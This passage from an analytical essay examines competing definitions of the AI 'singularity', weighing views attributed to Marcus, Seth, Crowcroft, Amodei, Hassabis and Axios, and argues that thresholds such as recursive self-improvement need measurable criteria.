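Marcus's method works only if his list of meanings is complete, and he left out the ones that are easy to satisfy. In Sandberg's catalogue, "accelerating change" requires only exponential growth in technology, which began long before 2026. Marcus could fairly say that nobody should care about such a weak meaning, but then he would be choosing between definitions instead of rejecting the claim under all of them.

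Seth's standard is much stricter. He says that a singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything", so one remaining weakness would mean it hadn't happened yet. In the same article, the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft mentions a more modest development, the point at which AI improves mainly by writing and optimizing its own code. He thinks this is slowly arriving but doesn't regard it as a singularity, since people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. The word "mainly" at least sets a threshold, provided someone can divide the credit for an improvement between people and machines.

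Crowcroft also accuses Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic of talking nonsense to keep the hype going. They have money at stake, which is a good reason not to take their word for it. But the accusation, like the comparison with religion, is about the speakers and can't show whether AI research is speeding up.

van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reported on two South African experts who agreed on the test but not on the verdict. This is a rarer and more useful kind of disagreement. People who share a test can settle such a disagreement by measuring again. Romano and Jackson would first have to decide whether they were discussing mathematics or control.

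### Life without the word

Some people who build AI already avoid the term or soften it. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential". Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has spoken of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Marcus thinks this is safer than what Altman and Musk said, and it is, because "foothills" leaves open how far away the singularity is.

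"The AI exponential" specifies a kind of growth, but not which quantity is growing or how fast. Axios uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which AI can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. It says the industry hasn't reached that point, since people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computers. This is far more informative than announcing that the singularity has begun, though someone would still have to decide how much guidance counts as minimal.
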